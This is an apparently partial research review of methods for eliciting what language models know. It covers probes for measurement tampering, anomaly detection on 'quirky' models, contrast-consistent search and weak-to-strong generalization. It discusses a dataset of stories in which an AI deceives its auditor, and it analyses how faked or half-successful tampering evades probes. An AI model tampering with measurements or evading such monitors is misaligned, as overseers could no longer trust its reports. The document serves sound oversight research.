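Training probes only on the trusted cases was a weak baseline, and on one dataset the probes scored well below chance. This dataset contains stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive its auditor instead of making the money. The probes tended to rate deception above real success. Although their training labels were correct, they had learned something associated with looking successful instead of success itself.

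Roger and colleagues tested four techniques that also use the untrusted cases:

- A probe learns to recognise cases in which the measurements contradict each other, on the theory that tampering which half succeeds resembles tampering which fully succeeds.
- A probe learns to separate trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look least like the trusted cases.
- The researchers erase the direction in the activations that best predicts "all measurements positive", and only then train a probe on the trusted cases.
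- They fine-tune the whole model but leave the untrusted positive cases out when training its overall verdict.

On the vault programs, all four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. They fall well short of it in the discussion but nearly match it in the summary table. Probing for contradictory measurements worked best on the stories, though far from perfectly. On the most realistic dataset, where the task is to judge whether a function that passes its tests is correct, none of the techniques closed much of the gap.

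The contradiction probe, like a search for a common cause, relies on disagreement between witnesses. In the vault data, 15% of the untrusted programs have some positive and some negative measurements, so the probe has many examples of failed tampering to learn from. It would have none if tampering always succeeded. Roger and colleagues consider two of their datasets less realistic because failed tampering doesn't leave strong evidence in them.

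### Flagging Bob's prompts

Mallen and colleagues also used quirky models to test mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual reasons behind an answer instead of for the truth. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case was from that pattern. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95.

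Part of that success may have come from the names. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could do well by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that signal correct answers and 16 that signal the faulty rule. They trained the detector on easy questions with four of the "correct" names and tested it with 12 other names of each type. With Mistral 7B and a standard detector, the extra names improved performance on only one dataset and often made it much worse.

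A detector that could also examine the unlabelled test cases had an average score of about 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, average scores on the datasets without arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. The researchers tried a wide range of features and scoring rules, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. Datasets that were hard for one detector tended to be hard for the others.

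On Llama, the detector did slightly better when Bob's answer agreed with Alice's (0.81) than when it differed (0.77). Under Christiano's proposal, this would be a success, because a right answer reached by Bob's rule is still abnormal. But the detector may have been responding to something the model learned about Bob-like names rather than to the rule.

### Looking for the truth without labels

If labels introduce the labeller's mistakes, one response is to do without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. They turn a question into two statements, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and train a probe on the model's activations for both. If the probe gives the statements probabilities p₁ and p₀, its loss is:

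(p₁ − (1 − p₀))² + min(p₁, p₀)²

The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second penalises it for giving both statements a probability of one half. The method needs a few known answers at the end to tell which side of the probe means "true". The hope was that few features of a model other than its knowledge would have this structure.

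Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss under contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. The probe outputs 1 for the "yes" statement and 0 for the "no" statement when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, which makes both terms of the loss zero. The labeller's belief about the diamond satisfies the loss as well as the diamond's location does, because someone who believes the diamond is there disbelieves that it isn't.

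"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" reports experiments on which feature contrast-consistent search, a method that trains probes without labels, finds in practice. Most used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, each film review was combined with the opinion of a character, Alice, chosen at random as positive or negative. Probes meant to find the sentiment of the review predicted Alice's opinion instead. Two simpler methods that also use no labels did the same. In another experiment, Alice answered questions about the topic of a text correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave the answer Alice would have given. The simpler methods did not.

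Farquhar and colleagues note that the film experiment does not prove the probe tracked Alice's opinion, because a probe that checked whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt would give the same results. They still expect better methods to keep finding people's beliefs instead of the fact. Their reasoning is that it is useful for a powerful model to represent what different groups of people believe, and those beliefs will satisfy whatever consistency conditions researchers add.

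Later tests on quirky models gave better results for the method. Mallen and colleagues found that its probes rarely followed the model's output when applied to Bob's prompts, though they were less accurate than probes trained with labels. But training on cases nobody can label, which was the method's main attraction, made it worse. It closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, compared with 15% when trained on everything.

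### Concepts that the models share with people

Bob's mistaken labels and those of the weak supervisors both had the effect that the screening-off argument predicts. How soon the effect appears depends on how hard the mistakes are to learn. These results should carry over to stranger systems, because the argument doesn't depend on the model's concepts.

The results from correct labels are different because they depend on what is easy for the model to learn. These experiments measure how far training is from the indifference that Friedl and colleagues' theorem assumes, and with present language models, training often favors reporting the truth. This is to be expected because language models learn from human writing, so they already represent concepts such as "Northern hemisphere" or "positive review", often in a form that a single weighted sum can read. For such a model, the direct translator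 is about as short as a reporter can be.

Making a language model larger does not necessarily bring it closer to the case that worries Christiano and colleagues, where the translator is longer than the simulator. In the quirky-model experiments, probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models, and in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But all these models had human text to learn from. The chess results are weak evidence of a different trend, since for a given supervisor, larger students closed a smaller share of the gap.

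Researchers can't easily test probes on questions that people can't answer, because scoring a probe requires an answer key. Mallen and colleagues give this as their reason for not using questions that defeat human experts. In place of such questions, they use ones that people can still check, such as sums with larger numbers and facts about smaller cities. On these, the human concept and the model's are likely to be close.
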